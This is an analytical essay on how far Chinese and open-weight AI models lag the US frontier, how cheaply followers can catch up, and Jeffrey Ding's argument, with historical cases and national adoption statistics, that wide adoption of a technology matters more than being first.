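Soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated how far the model was behind the US frontier in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although its Epoch score was a preliminary estimate from the few results available.

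Artificial Analysis chooses the tests in its index and how much each one counts. Work by AI agents and short programming tasks make up 58 per cent of the total, so the index is a fair guide to everyday usefulness. The research organisation Epoch AI instead fits a statistical model to the results of many tests. In a simple version, a model with capability c is expected to score

1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

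on a test of difficulty d, where s measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. This method can compare models that took different tests, and it takes account of how hard each test was.

All these figures measure past lags. A government may care more about how long the follower will need to match the leader's newest model, which requires a forecast. From the trend on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. That is about twice the past lag, because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of earlier models.

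### The measurements, newest first

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its latest comparison on 8 December 2026. It tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that, on a simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but they suggest that the two are close.

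AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has "broadly held" since the summer. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the lag behind Mythos 5 was four months for users of the hosted service and five for anyone who wanted a private copy. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already completed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

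The summer estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, did about as well as American models from February, a lag of four months. The institute also ran each model ten times on a simulated network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 only matched a model from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

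AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may stall because it lacks some hacking skill or because it cannot keep to a long plan, and AISI cannot tell which from the number of steps. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

Also in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 by asking it to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The best American models averaged 76 per cent, according to Shen's (2026) *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. They gained full control of the target for an average of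 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

The testers called these results preliminary and did not use them to estimate a lead in months. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have found those models less capable of hacking.

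The evaluation company Arena ranked the same Kimi K3 above the best American models at designing web pages (Axios, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). Results like this persuaded some observers that the lead was gone. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, whose report on the model was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He was nearly right about everyday tasks, but the hacking tests show he was wrong about at least one ability that governments care about.

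In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. The gap on its index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated an average lag of three months since 2023 and a gap of 7 points. On these figures, open-weight models were not catching up and may have fallen slightly further behind.

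In spring 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out that April, and found it about eight months behind the best American models. Hong explains that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four months to 14. It was longest for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. By the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. In Epoch AI's later data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 narrowly passed o3 in January 2026, after about nine months.

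In March 2026 the top American model was 2.7 per cent ahead of the top Chinese one in Arena's ratings, according to Stanford University's AI Index 2026. These ratings come from users who pick the better of two anonymous answers. The fall from nine to two per cent that Abiri cites comes from the same kind of rating a year earlier.

### Why the answers differ

| Published | Tester | Comparison | Lag |
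|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Still about 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
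| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 3 months on average |

Epoch AI found open-weight models three or four months behind closed ones and Chinese models seven months behind American ones, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The lags differ partly because Meta and other American companies also published weights, which kept the open-weight lag short in earlier years, and partly because the two comparisons used different rules for deciding when a model had caught up. In the comparison of open-weight and closed models, an open-weight model counts as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, the lag in early 2026 would be six months instead of four. The comparison of China and the United States used a rule closer to the strict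 one, treating two models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. AISI matched each open-weight model with an older closed one and compared their release dates, which captures the follower's lag at its shortest. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including the months when the follower has nothing new.

Percentages are the hardest to interpret. Arena's best models have ratings of around 1,500, so a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points. Under Arena's formula, users would then prefer the American model in about 56 per cent of comparisons. But the zero on this scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, users' choices would not change, but the lead would shrink to 1.6 per cent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per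 cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, but it used a different set of tests, so its figure cannot be compared with Stanford's.

Even a lag measured in months can mislead when progress speeds up, because the same lag then means a larger gap in capability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete, measured by how long it would take a human, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a leader four months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower can, and a leader seven months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. If the doubling took eight months, a leader six months ahead could handle tasks only 1.7 times as long. A follower that cuts its lag from six months to four can therefore still fall further behind in what its models can do if the doubling time drops from eight months to 4.7 over the same period.

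This also makes it risky to extend any trend far into the future. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's. By October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best American model, according to the Korean news report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). American companies have released stronger models since.

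### Models that outsiders cannot test

Published comparisons mostly cover released models, which may not include a laboratory's best. Anthropic gave its staff access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model, and even then only selected organisations could use it. The public could not use a model of that class until Fable 5 came out in June.

Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, so counting unreleased models widens the lead only if the leader waits longer before release. Suppose the leader holds each model for three months and the follower for one. If the lag between their public releases is five months, the lag between their laboratories is seven. The laboratory lag matters more if companies use their best models to develop the next ones, but foreign customers and small domestic businesses can only use the models on sale.

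Withholding models can also make a lead seem to disappear. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, Chinese models would soon match everything on the market, and the measured lag would fall to zero even though the real lag might be growing. scaling01 suspected that something like this explained Kimi K3's apparent success, because American laboratories were unsure what the government would let them release.

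Public tests can also make the follower look closer than it is. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for public tests. On Epoch AI's difficult mathematics test, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

### Why catching up gets cheaper

A follower can usually reach a given level of capability with less computing power than the leader used, because training methods have improved in the meantime. If the computing power needed for that level falls by a factor of k each year, a follower who is L years behind needs

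1 / k^L

of what the leader used. With k = 3 and a lag of nine months (L = 0.75), that is about 44 per cent. With a lag of four months it is 69 per cent, and with 14 months 28 per cent.

The estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, in which the requirement halves every eight months, corresponds to k = 2.8. A rough check using two models in Epoch AI's data gives a similar figure. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to train V3, which was released in December 2024 and scored 7 points higher. Training computing therefore fell by a factor of 6.4 in 21 months, or 2.8 a year, and the fall would be larger for a model that only equalled GPT-4. But two models from different companies are weak evidence, and the pace may have changed since. If k were 6, a follower nine months behind would need only 26 per cent of the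 leader's computing.

The formula covers only the final training run. The leader also pays for failed experiments, some of which the follower can skip. Suppose the leader spends $300 million on experiments and $100 million on the final run. Nine months later, a follower might spend $50 million on experiments and $44 million on the run, less than a quarter of the leader's total. If chips also got cheaper over those months, the follower would spend even less.

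The follower's models can also be cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model made less progress, so part of that saving reflects its weaker performance.

The leader gets the same savings, so low-cost imitation alone does not let the follower catch up. If the lag stayed at six months, the United States would always have the best model, but China would match each American model six months after its release.

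### Copied, taught or discovered

We cannot tell from a lag whether the follower copied, learned from published work or found the method itself. Computing power is a weak clue. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from three months earlier. If the computing power needed for a given score falls threefold each year (k = 3), DeepSeek should have needed about 76 per cent of what Anthropic used. It used about 12 per cent. At that rate, a saving that large would have taken almost two years, so DeepSeek must have had some other advantage, unless the estimate for Claude is badly wrong. DeepSeek may have learned from American models, but it may also have had better engineers, or Anthropic may have trained its model wastefully.

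Moonshot seems to have had a way to improve its Kimi models at hacking other than training on Claude's answers. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 may have been weak at hacking because Anthropic's safeguards block such requests, so anyone who trained on Claude's answers would have collected few examples. Hacking should then have remained a weakness, but three months later Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, whose answers only a small group of trusted organisations could obtain. The tests were different, so this result does not refute The Decoder's explanation.

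Closing one route and watching whether the lag grows would give better evidence. But the November limits on rented chips came so soon after the tighter defences against distillation that the effects of the two measures will be hard to separate.

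## When does wide adoption matter more than being first?

A lead of four to eight months is short compared with the time an economy needs to put a new technology to work. Inventors had an electrical generator in 1871, but American factories got little extra productivity from electricity until the 1920s. Scholars of national power disagree about whether a country can benefit from such a short lead.

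### An early monopoly or a slow spread

In leading-sector theory, which Wellisz says historians such as Paul Kennedy made popular, the profits come at the start. In this view, Britain overtook its rivals through new ways of making cotton cloth and iron, and the United States rose a century later through steel, chemicals and cars. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who argues for wide adoption, thinks general-purpose technologies work in almost the opposite way. He describes three differences in *General-Purpose Technologies and the Rise of Great Nations, With Jeffrey Ding* (2024), a podcast from the American think tank ITIF.

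| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Gains come early, before imitators catch up | Gains come after about four decades |
| Phase of advantage | Being first to innovate | Spreading the technology through the economy |
| Breadth | A few fast-growing industries | Most industries, each with its own further inventions |

The two theories also call for different kinds of education. A country that hopes to monopolise a new industry needs brilliant scientists and well-funded laboratories. Ding thinks a country seeking wide adoption depends more on "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors", because each bakery and shipyard needs someone to make the technology work. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview with another American think tank, he explains that an engineering discipline turns the best methods into standard ones that less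 expert people can follow. Colleges can then teach methods that a few specialists once had to learn by doing.

Ding does not want governments to give up on research. He expects several countries to have leading firms in any field as broad as electricity or AI, so none of them can keep all the innovations to itself. Those countries then pull ahead or fall behind over the following decades depending on how widely their businesses use what the leading firms invent.

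### Why the gains come late and go mostly to users

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?*, attribute part of the delay to a coordination problem. Producers improve a technology when they expect customers, and customers invest in using it when they expect it to improve. Each customer's investment also helps the others by giving the producer a reason to keep improving the technology, but nobody pays the customer for that help.

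Suppose a better electric motor would cost $100 million to develop, and its maker would earn $30 million from each industry that was ready to use it. The maker would lose $10 million with three industries ready, so it needs four. Each industry would have to spend $10 million redesigning its factories beforehand, and would gain $25 million from the motor. If all four went ahead, they and the maker would profit. But if one held back, the maker wouldn't develop the motor and the other three would lose $10 million each, so all four may wait. A large, reliable buyer can end this kind of deadlock, as the American military did in the early 1960s when it bought most of the first microchips.

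Customers also need time to reorganise. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest.

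Reorganizing a factory around smaller electric motors often required a new building, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still worked. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) found that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. It linked roughly half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of the smaller motors.

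Users also keep most of the value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming have captured about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit of their innovations since the Second World War, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. They get about 7 per cent at first, and competition then reduces that share by about a fifth each year. If the benefits last for ever and people discount future money at 9 per cent a year, the innovator's share of the whole is

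0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20),

or about 2.2 per cent. Nordhaus contrasted this with the share prices of the dot-com boom. The value of "new economy" companies rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would have been reasonable if they could keep 90 per cent of the benefits they created.

The 2.2 per cent figure is an average over a whole economy, and the owner of a strong drug patent keeps far more. Still, if innovators usually keep so little, a country gets a large part of the value of its inventions only when its own people and businesses use them heavily.

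Countries can differ in how heavily they use a technology long after it has reached all of them. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied the spread of 25 technologies over two centuries in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They found that the lag between a technology's arrival in rich and poor countries has shrunk greatly, but the gap in how intensively they use it has widened. In their model, slow arrival explains a good part of the growing income gap in the nineteenth century, while unequal use explains it in the twentieth. These comparisons mainly involve rich and poor countries, so they cannot show which of two rich rivals will pull ahead. To study that question, Ding examined three cases in which a rising power challenged the leading economy.

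### Britain, 1780 to 1840

Cotton production rose quickly after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame in the 1760s. But British industrial output and total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, did not begin to rise sharply until decades later (Foundation for American Innovation, *From Laboratory to Hegemony?*, 2024). Wellisz adds that textiles accounted for only a small part of that later growth. Ding attributes more of it to the use of machinery and the factory system in many industries at once.

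Britain had more people with a fair knowledge of mechanics than France, but it does not seem to have had better inventors. France produced many of the period's breakthroughs and trained an elite of engineers. In *Diffusion, innovation and the tech-politics underlying power transitions*, a review of Ding's book, Sharma and Goswami (2025) mention Britain's flexible apprenticeships and its mechanics' easy access to technical publications. Mechanics' institutes held evening lectures for people who worked during the day.

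The British case is a poor test of whether a country can lead without secrecy, because for most of the period Britain banned artisans from emigrating and machinery from being exported, even though some of both got out.

### The United States, 1870 to 1914

The American economy grew 5.3-fold between 1870 and 1913, while the British economy grew 2.2-fold. Much of the difference came from population growth, as the American population more than doubled. Output per person grew about 2.2-fold in the United States and 1.5-fold in Britain, enough for the United States to overtake Britain by about 1900.

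Germany was the scientific leader in this period, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. Ding's 2021 thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, explains the American success mainly through machine tools. These cut metal so precisely that parts were interchangeable, and workers could assemble a clock or a sewing machine without filing each piece to fit. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, who took the method from one industry to another.

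Two better-known explanations fit the evidence less well. One is the American army, whose armouries were among the first to make interchangeable parts. But small arms never contributed more than 0.3 per cent of the value added by American industry between 1850 and 1940, and later manufacturers learned more from clockmakers than from the armouries. The other is giant companies with assembly lines. But mass producers accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of manufacturing's contribution to productivity growth, and a third of the fifty largest plants made custom or speciality goods.

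Sharma and Goswami attribute the American lead to electricity instead. By 1912 the United States generated twice as much per person as Germany and five times as much as Britain. But the dates don't fit, because the United States had already overtaken Britain by 1900, when, according to David's figures, steam and water still drove nearly all factory machinery. Ding thinks machine tools match the timing better. His explanation therefore depends a good deal on picking the right general-purpose technology, which is easier for a historian looking back than for a government at the time.

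### German dyes and American chemical engineers

German companies dominated the market for synthetic dyes before the First World War, and scholars often cite this as a model of how a country profits from a leading sector. But the methods of making chemicals were also useful in oil refining, paper, food and many other industries. American engineers made these methods easier to apply across industries by dividing chemical production into "unit operations", such as distilling, filtering and drying. An engineer who had learned to distil petrol could apply much the same knowledge to alcohol.

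American universities made this approach a separate subject early in the twentieth century, but German universities did not do so until after the Second World War. German companies kept chemists and mechanical engineers strictly apart and had to train their chemists in engineering themselves. Ding reports that this led to more secrecy, less communication between companies and missed opportunities to share common processes.

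Having more graduates was not enough by itself to spread new methods widely. Between the wars, Britain had more accredited chemical engineers relative to its population than the United States, but its universities had weak links with industry, so new methods spread less widely there.

Ding treats chemicals only as supporting evidence, because the benefits came after 1914, when the United States was already ahead. The war also gave American companies a direct advantage, because their government seized German-owned patents and licensed them to those companies. Moser and Voena (2012) found that this increased American invention in the affected fields by about 20 per cent. Wide adoption in the United States was built partly on know-how that its government had taken from Germany, the leader in chemicals.

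### Japan, 1960 to 2000

By the 1980s Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics and in important parts of the semiconductor industry, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. In a 1990 *New York Times* poll, 58 per cent of Americans considered Japan's economic power a greater threat to their security than the Soviet Union's military power.

Japan's total factor productivity grew by 2.4 per cent a year from 1983 to 1991 but only 0.2 per cent a year in the 1990s. By 2002 the gap in output per person between Japan and the United States was wider than in 1980. Ding attributes this to Japan using computers less widely than the United States, especially in services, even though it excelled at making electronics. American universities set their own courses and trained a broad range of programmers and computer scientists, while Japan's education ministry tried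 to control the software curriculum centrally and build a few centres of excellence.

Japan is the most damaging case for leading-sector theory, because it had the dominant industries the theory requires and still did not overtake the United States. The case gives Ding's own theory what he calls "muted" support, because a country can fail to overtake another for many reasons. One obvious reason in Japan was the collapse of share and property prices in the early 1990s, which left the banks with bad loans for years. Growth would probably have slowed no matter how many computers Japanese offices had bought. Defenders of leading-sector theory can also cite the collapse to explain why Japan's dominant industries did not put it ahead.

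### What the reviewers dispute

Political scientists are usually wary of choosing cases by their outcome. In two of Ding's three cases a new country took the lead, so they can't be used to estimate how often a country adopts a technology widely and fails to rise. Ding raises this objection in his thesis and answers that he had to study periods when the leader changed to find out how technology brings about such a change. He left out the rise of Venice and the Dutch Republic because it came before the industrial revolution, and the Soviet Union because it never led in any of the main technologies. He also chose the cases that scholars most often cite in favour of leading-sector theory. That choice is a good answer to the charge that he picked easy cases, but a government still can't estimate from three cases how much it would gain from faster adoption.

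In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen suggest that a country with an early monopoly on a technology may also be more likely to adopt it widely. If so, it would be hard to tell which of the two caused the country's rise. They accept that Japan helps to separate the two effects, because it led in several industries without wide adoption. But one country cannot settle the matter, and firms close to an inventor often do get better advice and earlier access than firms abroad.

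David Kang thinks Japan was too small to catch up with the United States. He puts its population in the 1990s at about a third of America's, but Ding points out that it was about half. Even so, Japan would have needed twice the American output per person to match the total size of the American economy. Ding replies that he is interested in productivity as well as size, and that Japan's output per person had reached about 85 per cent of the American level. His reply works for productivity, where Japan could have taken the lead, but Kang is right that Japan's failure to match America's total output can be explained without reference to computers.

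Some of Ding's measures are also loosely defined. Wei and Solingen complain that he does not specify in advance which kinds of schools and colleges will work. He concedes that they changed from evening lectures in one century to computer science degrees in another, but says their purpose, to spread engineering skills, stayed the same. That is plausible, but it lets a historian find some institution that served this purpose in any successful country. Victor Seow, a historian of technology, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. A factory may buy a machine and hardly use it, and a government that wants to look modern may still count it as adopted.

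Daniel Drezner sees the main weakness as practical, because governments cannot easily recognise a general-purpose technology in advance and few politicians will plan for benefits that arrive decades later. Ding answers the first point with research that identifies such technologies early from the variety of patents that mention them. This method is useful but far from decisive, as the conflicting patent results for AI show. On the second point, he says that politicians who can't plan so far ahead can at least avoid damaging their own country, for example by not turning away foreign students who would become engineers there.

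### A late starter that adopts faster

A small hypothetical example shows when these arguments favour the adopter. Suppose the share of businesses using a technology in countries A and B is

A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − 8)))

B(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8(t − 6)))

where t is the number of years since A began. Both are S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as few businesses remain to convert. The numbers 8 and 6 are the years in which half of each country's businesses use the technology, and 0.5 and 0.8 set the speed. A begins with 1.8 per cent in year 0. B begins with the same share a year later.

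| Year | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 27% | 50% |
| 8 | 50% | 83% |
| 10 | 73% | 96% |

The curves cross when 0.5(t − 8) = 0.8(t − 6), which gives t = 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 years. By then only 6.5 per cent of businesses in each country use the technology, so A leads while there is little to gain. If the benefit each year is proportional to adoption, A's early lead is worth about two weeks of full use, and B's later lead is worth about two years of it.

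The result depends on B adopting faster. If both countries had a speed of 0.5, B would stay a year behind until nearly every business in both had the technology. The example also leaves out any monopoly profits A might earn in the first years, and treats every business as equally important. It would be a bad model for a new drug, where those early profits are most of the gain.

The example's most important assumption is that B gets the technology at all. A permanent ban would leave B with nothing. Each extra year that A withholds the technology postpones the crossing by another 2.7 years. An extra delay of six months moves the crossing only from year 2.7 to year 4. With two extra years, both countries reach 50 per cent in year 8, and B's total long-run benefit is no greater than A's.

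Sharma and Goswami make a similar point about India. They argue that a country can rely on adopting foreign inventions while trade is open, but that tariffs and export controls may cut it off, so India should also develop its own advanced AI. The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a good example of this danger. The danger is smaller for a technology that several countries sell or give away, and for open-weight models that a business has already downloaded.

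### How secrecy slows users at home

Secrecy and adoption conflict because nobody knows at the start what a general-purpose technology is good for. An AI laboratory cannot tell a shipyard how to reorganise its work, and the shipyard won't know either until its staff have tried the model, seen where it fails and discussed their experience with other yards. The laboratory also needs customers to use the model, because it learns from their complaints what to improve.

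However, users don't need to know how a technology is made. Factory owners could electrify their plants without knowing how to build a generator, and a hospital can use a model without knowing which data it was trained on. So a laboratory can keep its training methods and weights from rivals without much slowing adoption in most businesses, as long as it sells access to anyone in its own country. The secrecy does hold back universities and start-ups that want to build on its methods.

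Restricting access does much more damage. When the American government allowed only approved organisations to use Mythos 5, it was in effect choosing the users before anyone could know which uses would be most valuable. That may be sensible for a tool that can attack computer networks, but the same restriction on tools for ordinary work would exclude most of the small firms on which wide adoption depends.

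In the example of the two hypothetical countries, even a small slowdown in A's own adoption can outweigh the benefit of delaying B. Suppose A adopts secrecy rules that delay B by six months but also reduce A's own speed by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45. A then reaches 50 per cent adoption after 8.9 years instead of 8. This delay of almost eleven months is longer than B's, so B's long-run advantage grows from about two years of full use to about 2.4. If the rules slowed A by only a twentieth, A would lose about five months, and its position relative to B would improve slightly.

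Nobody has measured how much secrecy slows adoption, so a government cannot yet do this calculation with actual figures. The answer surely varies from one restriction to another. Ding points out that most productivity gains, even in the most advanced economies, come from ideas developed abroad. A country that shuts out foreign researchers and companies to protect its secrets may learn about those ideas later.

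Governments may still prefer secrecy for political reasons. Ding told ITIF that the benefits of wide adoption are spread thinly across every town and industry, so no group has much reason to lobby for it, whereas chip makers and AI companies lobby hard for policies that help them. Rob Atkinson, ITIF's president, gives the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as an example. An early version would have greatly expanded a federal programme that helps small manufacturers adopt new technology, but Congress dropped the expansion and kept tens of billions of dollars for chip factories.

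## Which countries are ahead in putting AI to use?

The United Arab Emirates and Singapore have the largest shares of people who use AI. Among European Union countries, Denmark has the largest share of firms that use it. The United States leads in developing AI but ranks 21st for the share of people who use it. China's position is hard to establish because one of the two main estimates of its AI users is almost four times the other.

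### People who have used a chatbot

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The company starts with anonymous data from its own software and adjusts them for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 per cent and Singapore second with 63.4, while Norway, Ireland and France were all just under 50. The United States was 21st with 31.3 per cent. China had 16.4 per cent, the same as Guatemala and Peru and slightly less than Mongolia. In the second quarter the American figure rose to 33.0 per cent but the country stayed 21st, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

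Of the 20 countries above the United States, only Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is home to a leading laboratory, although France and the Emirates develop models of their own. South Korea, for example, gained from work done elsewhere. In the first half of 2025 it was at 25.9 per cent, slightly behind the United States. Microsoft reports that Koreans' use of ChatGPT surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than earlier models. By the second quarter of 2026 South Korea had reached 40.6 per cent.

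These figures count someone who asks a chatbot one question in three months the same as someone who uses it all day. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) also notes that Microsoft covers only certain websites and apps and leaves out AI built into other software. Some countries without enough data get a regional average, which is presumably why Niger, Nigeria and Togo all have 10.1 per cent.

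Coverage is also limited in parts of China, and Microsoft's figure for the country looks much too low. It rose by only 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, when the world average rose by 1.5, even though Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu gave away large sums over the Lunar New Year that quarter to attract people to their chatbots. The China Internet Network Information Center, an official body that surveys internet users, counted 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, or 42.8 per cent of the population. Microsoft's percentage would mean about 160 million.

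An American survey offers a fairer comparison with the Chinese one. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2025. The Chinese percentage is a share of the whole population, including small children and the very old, so it understates use among people of working age. If all 602 million users were between 15 and 64, they would make up about 63 per cent of that age group. The true share is probably between 43 and 63 per cent, so China could be ahead of the United States or behind it.

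### How heavily people use it

Anthropic publishes an index of how much each country uses its Claude models. The index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with equal shares scores 1. Denmark scored 2.1 in November 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

Income explains much of the variation. In an earlier edition, Anthropic found that a country with 1 per cent higher output per person tended to score 0.7 per cent higher, so a country with twice the income of another would tend to have about 1.6 times the use. Israel and Singapore were among the leaders then. By July 2026 Australia was first, with more than six times the use its population would predict (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*).

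Microsoft ranks Australia only 11th. Both rankings could be right, because Claude is especially popular with programmers, and a few of them can generate a lot of use. Australia's rise may also be partly due to a change of method. The June 2026 edition sampled conversations every day, whereas each earlier edition sampled a single week (Anthropic, 2026). The index provides little information about China, where Anthropic does not sell Claude.

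The same data give a rough idea of how quickly AI is spreading within the United States. Anthropic assumed that each state's score A moves towards 1 according to

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁^β,

where t counts quarters and a smaller β means faster convergence. From August to November 2025, β was about 0.77. At that rate, a state that starts with a score of 2 falls to about 1.3 within a year. Important technologies of the twentieth century spread at a rate closer to 0.99, which would leave the state at 1.95. Anthropic's estimate is that use per person could be equal across the states in two to five years, compared with about half a century for earlier technologies.

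That forecast depends on a change over only three months. Random errors would also exaggerate the convergence between states, because a state that scores too high by chance will probably score lower the next time. Later data still show Claude use becoming more even within the United States, though not among countries. The ten heaviest-using states accounted for 38 per cent of use per person in early 2026, down from 40 per cent, while the top 20 countries' share of the world total rose from 45 to 48 per cent (Anthropic (2026)).

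### Firms that use AI

Official surveys of businesses give a different ranking, but they do not cover the same range of firms. The US Census Bureau found that 17 per cent of American firms used AI in March 2026, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of European firms did in 2025. The American survey covers firms of every size that have employees, while Eurostat counts only those with at least ten staff. Large firms adopt AI much more often than small ones (55 per cent of Europe's large firms used it), so the American rate may well be higher than the European one when firms of similar size are compared. The Census Bureau also changed its question in late 2025, from whether firms used AI to produce goods or services to whether they used it in any business function. The new wording alone raised the American figure sharply.

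Within Europe, the share of people who use chatbots is a poor guide to the share of firms that use AI:

| Country | People aged 15–64 using generative AI, early 2026 | Firms with ten or more staff using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 31.2% | 42.0% |
| Finland | 29.5% | 37.8% |
| Sweden | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| Bulgaria | 29.7% | 8.5% |
| Poland | 31.0% | 8.4% |
| Romania | 17.5% | 5.2% |

Danes and Poles use chatbots, which require only a phone, at about the same rate, but Danish firms are five times as likely as Polish ones to use AI. Danish firms were already among the most digital in Europe, with more of their records on computers where a model can use them.

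Even these surveys do not show whether firms have changed how they work. A company that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements counts the same as one that has reorganised its warehouses around AI. In Singapore, second in the world by Microsoft's measure, a government survey found that only 14.5 per cent of small and medium-sized firms used AI in 2024, up from 4.2 per cent a year earlier. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reports on a later Microsoft survey of people there who use AI at work. Two-thirds said they were producing work they could not have produced a year before, but only 24 per cent thought their company's leaders clearly agreed on an AI strategy, compared with a world average of 26 per cent.

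### Does China adopt faster?

Jeffrey Ding disputes the common view that Americans invent things and the Chinese put them to use. People who hold this view cite mobile payments, electric cars and high-speed trains. Ding told The Wire China that China does well with technologies that the government can order and pay for, and with cheap consumer apps. But businesses adopt a general-purpose technology only if it is profitable, and firms in poorer countries have less to spend on software.

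Ding sorted the indicators in several global indexes into those that measure innovation, such as the research spending of a country's top three firms, and those that measure its capacity to adopt technology, such as links between universities and industry. China ranked around the top ten for innovation but, on average, closer to fortieth for adoption. He also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He chose this low threshold because he wanted to count the places that could train ordinary AI engineers.

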